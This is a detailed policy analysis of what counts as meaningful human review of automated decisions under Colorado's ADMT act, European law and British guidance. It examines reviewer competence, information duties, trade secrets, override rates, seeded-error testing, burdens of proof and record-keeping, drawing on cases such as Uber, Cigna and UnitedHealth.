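Colorado's statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override and does not default to the output, and it also requires primary evidence and information about the software. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the statute requires only a trained individual with authority to override, which leaves out half of the definition. Because the legislature included the other requirements, rules on them do not automatically exceed the statute.

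### Authority, competence and time

A reviewer may have formal authority but be unable to use it. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the state's first attempt at detailed rules, therefore required deployers to keep upper management from steering reviewers and to protect reviewers from retaliation. A drafter could also require that reviewers who can confirm a refusal without anyone's approval be able to reverse one without it.

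To be competent under the August draft, a reviewer needed training in accurate and objective decision-making, in the factors the software uses, and in the subject itself, and had to know the subject well enough to recognise when more evidence would help. Training in the subject probably matters most, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the European standard to Uber, which said that its staff had checked fraud signals before it closed drivers' accounts. The court considered the staff's involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualified these employees to judge the cases, and no one had spoken personally with the drivers about the accusations.

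In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention. Its work covers time pressure, screen design and the organisation's processes as well as the individual reviewer. Colorado's adopted rules mention "the time reasonably necessary", but in the passages Staney quotes, the phrase helps decide whether the act covers a decision. A drafter should put the same words in the definition of review.

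Meeting these requirements costs money. AFSA (2026), which represents American consumer lenders, told Colorado that two months was too short to find qualified reviewers, train them, give them access to primary evidence and set up tracking. AFSA was objecting to the timetable, but its objection also suggests that many lenders do not have such reviewers now.

A demanding definition can backfire in Colorado. According to National Law Review, the test of commercial reasonableness includes the cost of review and the availability of qualified staff, so each new qualification gives a deployer another argument for refusing. The October draft limited this problem, according to Mondaq, by presuming review to be reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food, shelter or required medical care. The deployer could rebut the presumption by showing that review was impossible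 or could not change the outcome.

### What the reviewer needs to know

The case file matters most, because it can show that the software's facts are wrong or incomplete. In an example from the August draft, a property company uses software to predict whether tenants will pay rent, and declines to renew one tenant's lease. The data include violations of her rental agreement but not the investigations that cleared her of some of them. The software could work perfectly and still give the wrong answer, and a reviewer would find the error only by reading the tenant's own documents.

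Knowing the software's intended use helps the reviewer judge whether its output is relevant to the decision. Suppose the company's tool was built to predict missed loan repayments. A tenant who has fallen behind on a credit card but has never missed a rent payment might score badly, and a reviewer who knows what the score predicts can give more weight to the rent record.

A developer's list of known limitations helps reviewers only if it is specific. If the developer says that the software is unreliable for people with less than a year of credit history, a reviewer looking at a recent immigrant's refusal knows to ask for foreign bank statements. A warning that results "may vary between groups" doesn't tell the reviewer what to check.

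The categories of input show a reviewer which information the software did not use, such as a new job or a guarantor. They also prevent double counting. Without them, a reviewer who finds an old eviction in the file may treat it as independent support for a low score, when the eviction is the reason the score is low.

Colorado's definition is too weak on this point because it requires only categories of data. The reviewer also needs the values the software used for this person, because a sensible category such as "employment history" may contain someone else's records.

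A reviewer who knows the main factors behind an output knows which document to open first. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 650 points and refuses anyone below 600. One applicant loses 45 points for less than a year in her job, 20 for recent credit searches and 10 for moving house, which leaves her with 575. The reviewer discovers that her employer changed its name after a takeover and that she has worked there for nine years. Restoring the 45 points brings her to 620, and she gets the loan. If the mistake had been in the credit searches, correcting it would have brought her only to 595.

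The reviewer needs to know which factors affected the score, how much each one counted, and the cut-off. With a points table, simple arithmetic gives each factor's effect. In more complex models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, and different methods of explanation can rank the factors differently. The developer can test an explanation by changing the stated factor and running the case again. If the score barely changes, that factor was not the main reason.

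A drafter could put the whole list into one duty:

> Along with the case file, the deployer must give the reviewer the software's output and any cut-off applied to it; the data about the person that the software used, and the source of each item; the factors that most affected the output, and by how much; and the intended use and known limitations of the software version that produced the output.

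The last words matter because the developer may have updated the software between the refusal and the review.

### How the information reaches the reviewer

Most deployers buy their software, and much of this information therefore comes from the developer. Colorado's act requires developers to tell deployers about intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and the categories of data used in training. Developers must also provide instructions for use, monitoring and human review, and give notice of material updates.

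These duties do not quite cover what the reviewer needs. They cover the data that trained the software, but do not expressly include the data it uses to score a person or the factors behind an individual output. A broader clause requires developers to supply whatever else a deployer reasonably needs, but it refers only to the section on notices, and the right to review is in the next section. A drafter who copies the act should make the clause refer to both sections.

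The August draft addressed part of the gap. It said that a developer "should" include instructions, "as appropriate", for working out the primary factors behind an output. Those words probably leave the developer free to decide whether to include them.

The chain is longer when one company builds its product on another's, as when a recruiting tool runs on a general language model. Under the October draft, the company in the middle had to pass on the documentation it received and write its own. According to Mondaq, companies further down the chain could rely on that documentation unless they actually knew it was materially wrong or incomplete. A mistake in the first company's documentation could therefore reach every reviewer without anyone breaching a duty to check it.

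The act also exempts a developer from these duties if nobody marketed, sold or configured its product for such decisions. An employer that scores applicants with a general-purpose model may therefore have no developer bound by these duties. The employer must still equip its reviewers, and it should not use the scores if it cannot.

In Europe, Article 13 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also include the information deployers need to interpret the output. Article 26 will make deployers responsible for choosing competent overseers.

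Good documentation may reach the deployer but not the reviewer. Colorado requires that the reviewer "has access to" the information, which a deployer could satisfy by posting a long manual on an internal website. A mandate can avoid this by requiring the deployer to give the reviewer the information with the case file.

### Trade secrets

Under Colorado's definition, the reviewer need not receive "proprietary source code, model weights, or other trade secrets". Few reviewers could use model weights, but the exception for "other trade secrets" is more troublesome because a developer could claim that the factors themselves are secret, as SCHUFA did.

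Under the August draft, a developer that withheld information had to cite its legal authority, and if it relied on trade secrecy, it had to supply a substitute that met the duty without revealing the secret. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warned employers that they would not comply with the draft if they could not explain how the software had influenced a decision, so they would have needed vendors willing to give them that information.

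Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) reads the August draft as requiring employers to tell rejected applicants the reasoning and primary factors behind the software's output. The October draft dropped the separate duty to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, according to Mondaq. It still required a specific and accurate account of the software's role, but a vendor could find it easier to withhold the factors behind that output.

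Trade secrecy is a much better reason for withholding information from the public than from a reviewer. A company does not lose a trade secret by disclosing it to someone who has agreed to keep it confidential, and businesses share secrets with auditors and suppliers in this way all the time. The statute could therefore leave trade secrets out of the reviewer's definition and add a consequence:

> A developer may require the reviewer to keep information confidential but may not withhold it. A reviewer who does not receive the information must decide the case without the output.

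### What the affected person is owed

The affected person needs enough information to decide whether to object and what evidence to send, while the reviewer needs enough to judge whether the objection is right. Some of this information is the same, but only the reviewer needs a list of the software's technical limits.

The EU Court of Justice considered the affected person's position in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which concerned a customer refused a €10 phone contract. Austria's data protection authority had ordered the credit company to disclose meaningful information about the logic of its assessment, but the company invoked trade secrecy. The information it did release seemed to show that the customer was a good credit risk, which made the refusal harder to understand.

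The Court rejected both a bare formula and a detailed account of every computing step, because an ordinary person has to be able to follow the explanation. It suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. The lender would tell the invented loan applicant that one more year in her job would have raised her score above the cut-off, and she would see that it had her job history wrong.

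The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Colorado's act lets the deployer decide for itself, as long as it tells the person that it has withheld something. The person must then persuade the attorney general to investigate.

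California gives the affected person more than Colorado does in one respect. According to Zweifel-Keegan, people can ask how the software processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. California's test for reviewers doesn't list these items, so a rejected applicant could know more about the score than the reviewer does.

Crenshaw objected to a provision in Colorado's October draft that treats a person's final score as personal data that they can request. He argued that applicants could use scores to work out how a proprietary model operates, and that fraudsters could benefit. A competitor could learn a good deal from thousands of scores and sets of data but very little from one of each, so a limit on bulk requests would meet most of his concern.

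### Replacing "does not default"

The duty not to "default to the system output" concerns the reviewer's state of mind. A reviewer who agrees with the software after studying a file for an hour can say that they did not default, but so can one who agrees after a second.

The August draft treated a full reversal as an outward sign of meaningful review. Under that rule, a reversal would count as meaningful but a confirmation would remain in doubt, even though many refusals are correct and reviewers who override software often make decisions worse. The U.S. Department of Labor's rules on appeals in employer health plans use a similar phrase, requiring a review that gives no deference to the first decision, but they also require the reviewer to consider everything the claimant submits, including material the first decision-maker never saw.

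An observable duty would say what the reviewer has to do:

> Before confirming an adverse outcome, the reviewer must open each document on which the outcome depends; state in writing, without relying on the output, which facts justify the outcome and which document shows each fact; and answer each point the affected person has raised. If the facts do not justify the outcome under the deployer's criteria, the reviewer must change it.

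A Michigan investigator could not have satisfied this clause by citing prorated wages, because those came from the program, and Cigna's doctors could not have satisfied it in 1.2 seconds. A reviewer could still start from the software's answer and look for facts to support it, so for the most serious decisions a drafter might also require reviewers to make a provisional decision before they see the output.

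The clause causes trouble for a lender whose only criterion is the score, because no set of facts justifies the refusal without it. Colorado's August draft met this problem in an example about a store card. The reviewer checks that the software worked and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold, then confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. For a store card, that may be all the review that is worth paying for. But it would be more honest to exempt the decision than to call this check meaningful review. Where more is at stake, the statute could provide an alternative:

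> If the deployer's only criterion is a score, the reviewer must check the data behind the score against the sources of that data and consider any relevant fact that the software did not use. The reviewer must be able to depart from the score because of such a fact.

Colorado's duty covers "relevant, available primary evidence," so a deployer that keeps the score and deletes the application has little evidence to review. The duty should extend to evidence the deployer could reasonably obtain, including by asking the affected person.

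### Independence and outside reviewers

The August draft required that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. The securities industry argues, with some force, that competence and authority are enough. If software alone refused an application, no person made the first decision, and any competent employee can review it afresh. In a specialised business, the only person who understands the product may also be the one who made the decision.

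However, people tend to defend their own decisions, and a junior employee will not easily overturn a manager's. The Labor Department's rules for health plans bar both the original decision-maker and their subordinates from deciding the appeal, with no exception for feasibility. Large organisations can evidently work with such a rule. Mondaq's account of Colorado's October draft mentions authority, expertise and protection from steering, but not separation from the first decision-maker. Colorado's department may have accepted the industry's argument.

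A workable compromise is to require a different person, though not necessarily one from a separate department, to do the review whenever a human made or approved the first decision. The rule should also bar whoever chose the software's cut-off from reviewing, since reversing a decision may imply that the cut-off is wrong.

A small business may have nobody else who can review a decision. The October draft allowed an outside reviewer if the deployer remained accountable, the contract protected individual decisions from the deployer's influence, and the deployer supervised only administration and performance. American health insurance already uses a similar arrangement. When a patient takes certain denials to external review under the federal process, an independent organisation makes a decision that binds the plan. The plan must rotate cases among several such organisations and may not reward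 them for upholding denials.

The software's developer is a riskier choice of reviewer, because finding errors would reflect badly on its own product. A statute that lets small landlords use the developer as reviewer should at least require a flat fee per case and a reviewer with the power to bind the landlord.

### Software that helps the reviewer

Staney reports that Colorado's adopted rules say AI "may not assist" in the review. The October draft had allowed tools used only to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information, provided they did not count as automated decision-making technology.

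The August draft's absolute ban would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which required deployers to repeat the decision-making process after correcting a person's data and allowed a reviewer to have faulty software repaired and run again. In many cases, the software would then produce the new decision. The ban could also exclude useful help, such as the accuracy warnings that improved doctors' diagnoses in one trial.

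A better rule would limit the software to finding, translating and displaying documents, recalculating a score from corrected data, and warning of possible errors. It would bar the software from recommending an outcome or assessing the person, and require the reviewer to open the original of any document they relied on. If the deployer bases a new refusal on a recalculated score, the affected person should be able to request review of that refusal too.

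### Deadlines

Colorado's adopted rules give a deployer 10 days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to complete it. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months for complex cases. The Platform Work Directive allows two weeks. The Labor Department's rules for health plans set time limits according to the stakes, from 72 hours for an urgent claim to 60 days for a bill for treatment already given.

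The steps before the review can take longer than the review itself. A Colorado deployer has 30 days to send the notice of an adverse outcome and 15 days to answer a request for more information about the software. Someone who waits for both and asks for review the day the information arrives could get the result of the review 90 days after the refusal. Waiting for their personal data before asking for review can add another 45 days, for a total of 135.

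By then, a landlord will usually have let the flat. The August draft tried to prevent this by requiring deployers to suspend an adverse outcome during review "where possible", which helps a tenant facing non-renewal far more than a new applicant. Deadlines should therefore follow the speed of the decision. A statute could require an answer within three working days where someone else may get what the applicant wants, and allow 30 days where the deployer can still grant it later. Where the decision would take away something the person already has, the deployer should let them keep it until the reviewer replies.

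## Proving that the reviewer had the information and used it

A definition of human review is useful only if a court or regulator can find out whether a particular review met it. Suppose a benefits agency's software finds a $900 payment in a woman's bank account, treats it as undeclared income and recommends stopping her housing benefit. A reviewer confirms the recommendation. The payment was a refund of travel expenses, and her employer has sent a letter explaining this. To show that the review was real, the agency has to prove that the reviewer had access to the letter, opened and weighed it, and could have continued the benefit because of it.

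Each of these can fail on its own. The letter may sit in an archive that reviewers can't search, or a reviewer who can open it with one click may never do so. A reviewer may read the letter but still decide from the system's output. Or the reviewer may believe the letter and still confirm the refusal, because every reversal needs a manager's approval and the manager never gives it. A deployer that says its reviewers "have full access to the file" has claimed only that the letter was available.

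### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | How people can fake it | How an honest record can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | The file was available; the reviewer could change the result | Grant a power that managers punish people for using | Reviewers may leave a power unused because the software is right |
| Access log | The reviewer opened the file | Open every document in a burst, or share a login | Software may preload documents nobody reads; a reviewer may work from a printout |
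| Time per case | The reviewer opened and weighed the file | Leave the file on the screen | An average hides skipped cases; easy cases need little time |
| Written reasons that cite the file | The reviewer weighed it | Reuse a template, or have a language model write them | A careful reviewer may write badly |
| Override rate | The result could have changed | Reverse a few trivial cases | The rate means little without the software's error rate |
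| Seeded-error test | Reviewers weigh what they open | Plant obvious errors, or warn reviewers | Small samples give rough results |
| Training record | The reviewer attended a course | Click through the slides | Trained people still miss errors |

Average review times can be misleading. In the hiring round with 400 applicants, suppose the manager spends ten minutes on each of the top 20 files and one second on each of the other 380. Her average is 31 seconds per applicant, which seems fast but possible, although she read nothing about 95 percent of them. A regulator should ask for the time spent on each rejected person, or at least the median, which here is one second.

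Written reasons are weaker evidence that a reviewer read the file than they used to be. A reviewer who had to explain in her own words why a letter did not help the claimant probably had to read it. Now a language model can write a paragraph that cites the right page of the right document, and a reviewer can paste it in. Colorado's rule that AI may not assist in a review addresses this only if someone checks. The sequence and timing of events in the log can help with that check. For example, if the reasons appeared four seconds after the reviewer opened a 30-page file, she did not write them.

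A judgment that the reviewer recorded before seeing the output is harder to discount, and one of Colorado's August standards accepted it as evidence. The system, not the reviewer, should set the time stamp, or a deployer could backdate the entry.

A deployer could also test whether the output controls the result by giving pairs of reviewers the same closed files and showing one a recommendation to refuse and the other a recommendation to approve. Careful reviewers would mostly agree with each other. If the two nearly always reach opposite decisions, each following the software, the file is having little effect, even if access logs show that they opened it.

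Business groups have asked for simpler evidence of meaningful review. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the state to name objective indicators that a person kept a meaningful part in the decision, such as authority to review relevant information, consider additional factors, and approve, modify or reject a recommendation. Those indicators are easy to check, but they all describe what the reviewer was allowed to do, so the benefits reviewer who never opened the employer's letter would satisfy every one.

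### What an override rate means

Deployers like to cite override rates because any case-management system can produce them. Colorado's adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, also accept evidence that an employer made a decision "not consistent with the ADMT output", where ADMT is the state's term for automated decision-making technology. One such decision shows that the manager could disagree in that case, but an override rate across thousands of cases is much harder to interpret.

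Suppose reviewers override 2 percent of 1,000 outputs, or 20. If the software errs in 2 percent of cases, the overrides may be exactly the 20 wrong outputs, which would be perfect review. If the software errs in 10 percent of cases, there are 100 wrong outputs, and reviewers missed at least 80 of them even if every override was justified. If five of the overrides reversed sound outputs, they missed 85.

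In general, when the error rate *e* is higher than the override rate *r*, reviewers must have missed at least a fraction 1 − *r*/*e* of the errors. If they override 2 percent of outputs and 4 percent are wrong, they missed at least half the errors. They may have missed more. In the case that looked perfect, the reviewers might have overridden 20 sound outputs and let all 20 wrong ones through.

An override rate is useless as proof that reviewers used the information they had until someone measures the error rate independently, for example by checking a random sample of decisions against primary evidence. Changes in the override rate can still be worth investigating. If overrides fall from 6 percent to 1 percent in the month after a manager starts ranking reviewers by speed, a regulator has good reason to ask why. A statute should require deployers to report the rate but should not set a target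 for it, since reviewers can meet any target by reversing cases at random.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

A seeded-error test avoids the problem because the tester knows which outputs are wrong. Airport X-ray machines have long done something similar, inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags and recording whether the screener spots them. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. It also expects organisations to document the sample size, target accuracy and tolerated error when they plan their tests, which makes it harder to choose a pass mark after seeing the score.

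Suppose a tester plants 40 wrong outputs among a reviewer's cases and the reviewer catches 6. The detection rate is 15 percent. With only 40 errors, chance can strongly affect the result, so the tester should also give a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 29 percent. Roughly, a reviewer with a true rate anywhere in that range could plausibly have caught 6 of the 40.

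That is precise enough for some purposes. If the law required reviewers to catch half of seeded errors, this one would clearly fail. If it required a quarter, the result would be inconclusive. A reviewer who catches 32 of 40 has a rate of 80 percent and an interval of about 65 to 90 percent, so it would be unclear whether their true rate met a pass mark of 70 percent. With 400 seeded errors and 60 caught, the rate is again 15 percent, but the interval narrows to about 12 to 19. Few reviewers could take a test that long. A deployer with ten reviewers could instead give each of them 40 errors and get a fairly good estimate for the group, but would know much less about each person.

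The test also has to include sound outputs and count how many the reviewer wrongly reverses. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects every output would catch all 40 errors and get a perfect score.

Testers can accidentally make a test too easy by including too many errors, because people find rare things harder to spot than common ones. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, participants missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained a target, and about 30 percent when only 1 percent of them did. A test in which half the files are wrong will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors if only one in fifty of their ordinary files is wrong. Deployers should spread the seeded files over weeks of normal work, use invented people so that no real claimant waits on a fake case, and copy the kinds of error that audits have found.

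### How courts and regulators have judged the evidence

The Dutch litigation against Uber shows that the outcome can depend on what a court expects the deployer to support with evidence. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that a specialist team investigated fraud signals and that two of its employees had to agree before the company closed a driver's account. In March 2021 the court accepted that people had made the decisions. The Court of Appeal heard largely the same account but reached the opposite conclusion in April 2023, because Uber had not supported that account with evidence. The agreement of two employees showed that two people had taken part, but not whether either had considered the case.

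The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. In October 2023 the district court found that the company had not fully complied and owed €584,000 in penalties, far more than it would have owed for the original failure under most laws on automated decisions.

The appeal court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. That case mainly concerned drivers' access to their data and the automated decisions behind it, though it is often described as a case about dismissals. The district court had already treated Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay, for rides its system classified as invalid, as decisions without human involvement, so Ola had no review to prove. The appeal court also required Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles.

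For a report published in spring 2026, the ICO asked employers in Britain how they used automated recruitment tools. Most said the tools only supported decisions. Hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and chose who went through. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when they had many applications, and managers were often unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants.

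In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager every candidate's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. The employer could produce a permission setting, a training record and a click by a named manager for each rejected candidate, and would still lose, because none of them shows that she weighed a red candidate's answers.

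The ICO judges human involvement separately for each candidate, so the same hiring round can contain meaningful involvement for the people who got interviews and none for those who didn't. Employers also can't count the people who chose the tool's weights, since they did that work long before anyone applied. An employer can either give every candidate a real review or accept that the rejections are automated and provide notice, human intervention and a way to contest them. The ICO did not fine anyone in this report, and no court has yet tested its reading of the new British articles.

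In the American insurance cases so far, the wording of the contract has mattered more than suspiciously short review times. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds a claim, which comes to about 100 hours for two months of denials. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 denials together took about ten seconds. Cigna argued that the software only checked whether a test matched the diagnosis on the bill, and that doctors did not need the medical file for that. If so, the reviews were short because the question was narrow. Patients could reply that their plans promised an answer to the broader question of whether the treatment was medically necessary.

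Patients sued in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Cigna said at the time that it could not confirm that the batch process had been used on these patients' claims, and only Cigna had the records to check. In March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead. Under the plans, a medical director was to decide medical necessity, and Drozd found it plausible that Cigna had abused its discretion by treating the batch process as such a decision. He was ruling on the patients' allegations, before either side had to prove anything.

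*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* was filed in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The families say that UnitedHealth cut off care based on the estimate, against the advice of patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and that clinicians make coverage decisions. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He kept two that rest on documents in which the insurer told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In September 2025, the court refused UnitedHealth's request to split evidence-gathering into stages. Neither insurance case had by then produced a ruling on how long a doctor must look at a file.

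Drafters should be careful with the 90 percent error rate alleged in the complaint against UnitedHealth. The figure is based on the allegation that patients won about nine in ten of their appeals, but the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with nothing known about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 percent, though it could still be unacceptably high. Only a review of a random sample of the denials nobody appealed would show how high it is.

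Better evidence came from inside the company. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the program predicted. Even a case manager with a complete file and formal authority to extend a stay could hardly use them under that target. Investigators who want to know whether the result could have changed should ask for performance targets before access logs.

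### Who has to prove what

Rules differ on who loses when evidence is missing. Ordinarily it is the complainant, as some French claimants found when they could not prove that an algorithm had played a part. Winning is even harder when an American employer's health plan gives the insurer discretion, because a court normally asks only whether the insurer abused that discretion and usually looks at the file the insurer compiled.

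A statute can put the burden on the deployer instead, as California's SB 947 does for dismissals. The GDPR partly does this by making controllers responsible for being able to demonstrate compliance. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU Court of Justice held that the controller has to prove its security measures were appropriate when someone sues for damages. By the same reasoning, a controller should have to prove that its reviewers took a real part in the decision, although the person suing still has to prove the harm. This burden is heavy for a deployer whose reviewer worked carefully but kept no record, but it is fair if the law told the deployer beforehand what to record.

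A presumption against deployers without records joins the two ideas. American wage law has had something like it since *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), in which a pottery's time records did not show all the hours that people had worked. The Supreme Court held that the workers needed only enough evidence for a reasonable inference about their hours, after which the employer had to disprove it or pay. A drafter could write:

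> If a deployer cannot produce the record of a review that this Act requires, a court or regulator must presume that no human review took place. The deployer may rebut the presumption only with other evidence made at the time of the review.

The last sentence excludes a manager's later testimony that she always reads everything. The drafter should avoid the opposite presumption, that a complete record proves a proper review, because deployers would then work on the record at the expense of the review. A complainant should still be able to rebut a complete record with a poor test score or a log that contradicts it.

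Colorado's presumption of material influence requires the deployer to produce evidence about whether the act applies. A deployer that refuses review as not commercially reasonable must also justify the refusal. But the act has no special rule on the burden of proof for poor reviews, so the attorney general presumably has to prove that a review was poor. A deployer that wants to save money is therefore safer giving a poor review than openly refusing one.

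The state's enforcement policy could make this worse. According to Crenshaw, the department wrote in its October cover letter that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. A deployer with detailed records of careless reviews could look like an intentional violator, while one with no records could look merely disorganised. The presumption quoted above would remove the advantage of having no records.

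### When a company says review is not commercially reasonable

Colorado's act requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the department's rules say how to judge it. The Colorado Department of Law's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026), the August draft, listed seven factors to weigh together, none of them decisive:

- the type of review required
- the magnitude of the harm
- whether the adverse outcome is reversible
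- the value of reviewing the available primary evidence
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

The October draft kept all seven, according to Mondaq. National Law Review's account of the adopted rules doesn't mention reversibility or the deployer's size, though its list may be incomplete. The requirement of specific evidence remains.

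The rules don't define "specific evidence" in those accounts, but a cost calculation would be a good start. Suppose a shop's credit arm gets 400 review requests a year from people refused a store card, and each review takes 15 minutes of someone paid $50 an hour. The reviews would cost $5,000 a year, or $12.50 each. A company that called this unreasonable should have to show why with its own counts of requests, minutes and wages, not just claim a "significant operational burden". If it says it has nobody qualified, it should also have to provide a price quote from an outside reviewer.

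Two of the factors favor companies that never prepared. A business with no trained reviewers faces a high cost for its first review and can truthfully say that none are available. A business that has never reviewed a refusal has no data on how often review changes the result, so it can call the value of review speculative. A statute should not let a deployer rely on a shortage of reviewers that it could have avoided by hiring, and should require the deployer to review a sample of cases before claiming that review is worthless.

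In the August draft, a deployer could rebut the presumption that protects basic needs by showing that the review "could not change" the outcome. This test works when a fixed rule decides the case. In another of the draft's examples, an organisation helps home buyers with closing costs if they earn no more than $75,000. A reviewer could not help an applicant who agrees that she earns $90,000, but could help one who says that the software counted her brother's salary as hers. The deployer should therefore have to show that the result would stand even if everything in the person's request were true.

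In its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), SIFMA, the trade association for American securities firms and banks, asked the state for a broader exception. Businesses could refuse review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card denials and rejected job applications, as long as the notice says which criteria led to the refusal. SIFMA also asked the department to limit basic human needs to things like food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to make clear that lending is never one of them.

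High volume is a weak reason to refuse a request, because answering one doesn't cost more when the company has turned down a million other people, and large companies can spread the cost of training reviewers over more cases. Stating the criterion also doesn't help someone whose data were wrong. SIFMA's argument is stronger where the stakes are small, but the list already includes size of harm. Its point about lending goes too far for mortgages, since a family wrongly refused can lose the house they were about to buy.

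### What to record, and what it costs

The August draft required deployers to keep records of each review. The records had to cover the reviewer's identity, authority and training, time stamps, and the primary evidence available, including anything the affected person submitted. They also had to cover the reviewer's access to information about the software's uses, limits, inputs and principal factors. Finally, they had to show whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output, and include a written justification. The affected person would receive the decision, the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons, which had to be specific to the evidence and not "a recitation of the ADMT's general logic".

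Most of this list concerns what information the reviewer had. Only the time stamps and the justification bear on whether the reviewer opened the evidence and weighed it. A drafter could easily improve the requirements by adding a record of the documents the reviewer opened, next to the list of those available. In the housing benefit case, the records would show that the employer's letter was available but not opened.

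Industry has objected to the work involved. SIFMA argued that existing business records should satisfy the rule and that existing dispute and complaint procedures should count as review. Crenshaw complained that the department had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost. This is a fair criticism, since the department asks businesses to prove their own costs with specific evidence. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) noted that the definition of material influence alone could make organisations preserve evidence of independent judgment, separately from the record of each review.

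Once set up, case-management software can record identities, times, documents and outcomes automatically, so the reviewer's only extra work is writing the justification. If that takes five minutes, the benefits agency in the earlier example, which spent 280 hours reviewing 1,120 cases on request, would need roughly another 93 hours a year. That is a third more, but still little time for an agency issuing 100,000 decisions. If reviewers checked all 20,000 adverse decisions, the justifications would take about 1,667 hours, roughly one full-time post.

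SIFMA is partly right about existing records. If a loan officer noted in the file which pay slip she checked and why it did not help, the file already contains what a regulator needs, and copying it into a new form would waste her time. A complaint log with only "reviewed, decision upheld" lacks that information. The law should specify what the record must contain and let the deployer choose the format.

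Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, argued for records made at the time of the review in a comment to the department. She summarises the comment in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026). She separates the factors that produced an output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. An applicant might learn that the employer considered "employment information", which gives her nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, she can challenge the count, the requirement or the way the employer applied it. A record of what the reviewer considered then shows whether anybody looked at her challenge.

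Keeping records also changes how reviewers work, sometimes for the worse. A reviewer who must explain a decision may look harder at the file, but she may also learn which phrases never attract questions. Lawyers will worry that a frank note ("score looks wrong, no time to check") will turn up in court, and deployers may avoid testing their reviewers for fear of the results. American fair-lending law partly addresses this by letting a lender that voluntarily tests its own compliance keep the results privileged if it corrects the problems it finds. A review statute could protect extra tests in a similar way while requiring a basic annual test whose results always go to the regulator. The drawback is that complainants would not see some of the most useful evidence.

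### Reviewers' privacy and how long to keep the records

Access logs and time stamps also let employers monitor reviewers. An employer could use them to rank staff by speed, which would undo much of the benefit, or to pick out those who overturn too many refusals. European law already limits this somewhat. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights faulted national courts for failing to check whether an employee had been notified that his messages were monitored and how extensive the monitoring was. German works councils have a say over any technical system that can monitor employees' performance. American reviewers have much less protection, so a statute there should let employers use the logs to check the quality of reviews, but not to set speed targets or discipline a reviewer for a single override.

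Test scores need similar care. For the reviewer who caught 6 of 40 seeded errors, the highest plausible true detection rate is about four times the lowest. That is too uncertain to justify dismissal, but the score is a good reason to retrain the reviewer and recheck the refusals they confirmed. The ICO recommends having a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable.

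The person affected has a claim to some of this information, but usually not to the reviewer's name. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, a man wanted to know who had looked at his account data. The EU Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why employees had consulted the data. He could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and provided that the employees' rights were taken into account. Similarly, Colorado's August draft required the deployer to record the reviewer's identity but did not require the deployer to send it to the consumer. A code number lets a regulator trace one reviewer's decisions without giving the reviewer's name to an angry applicant.

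Retention periods vary widely. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Colorado's act sets a period of three years. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The AI Act is also one of the few laws to require a record of the human check itself, because logs from remote biometric identification systems must identify the people who verified the match.

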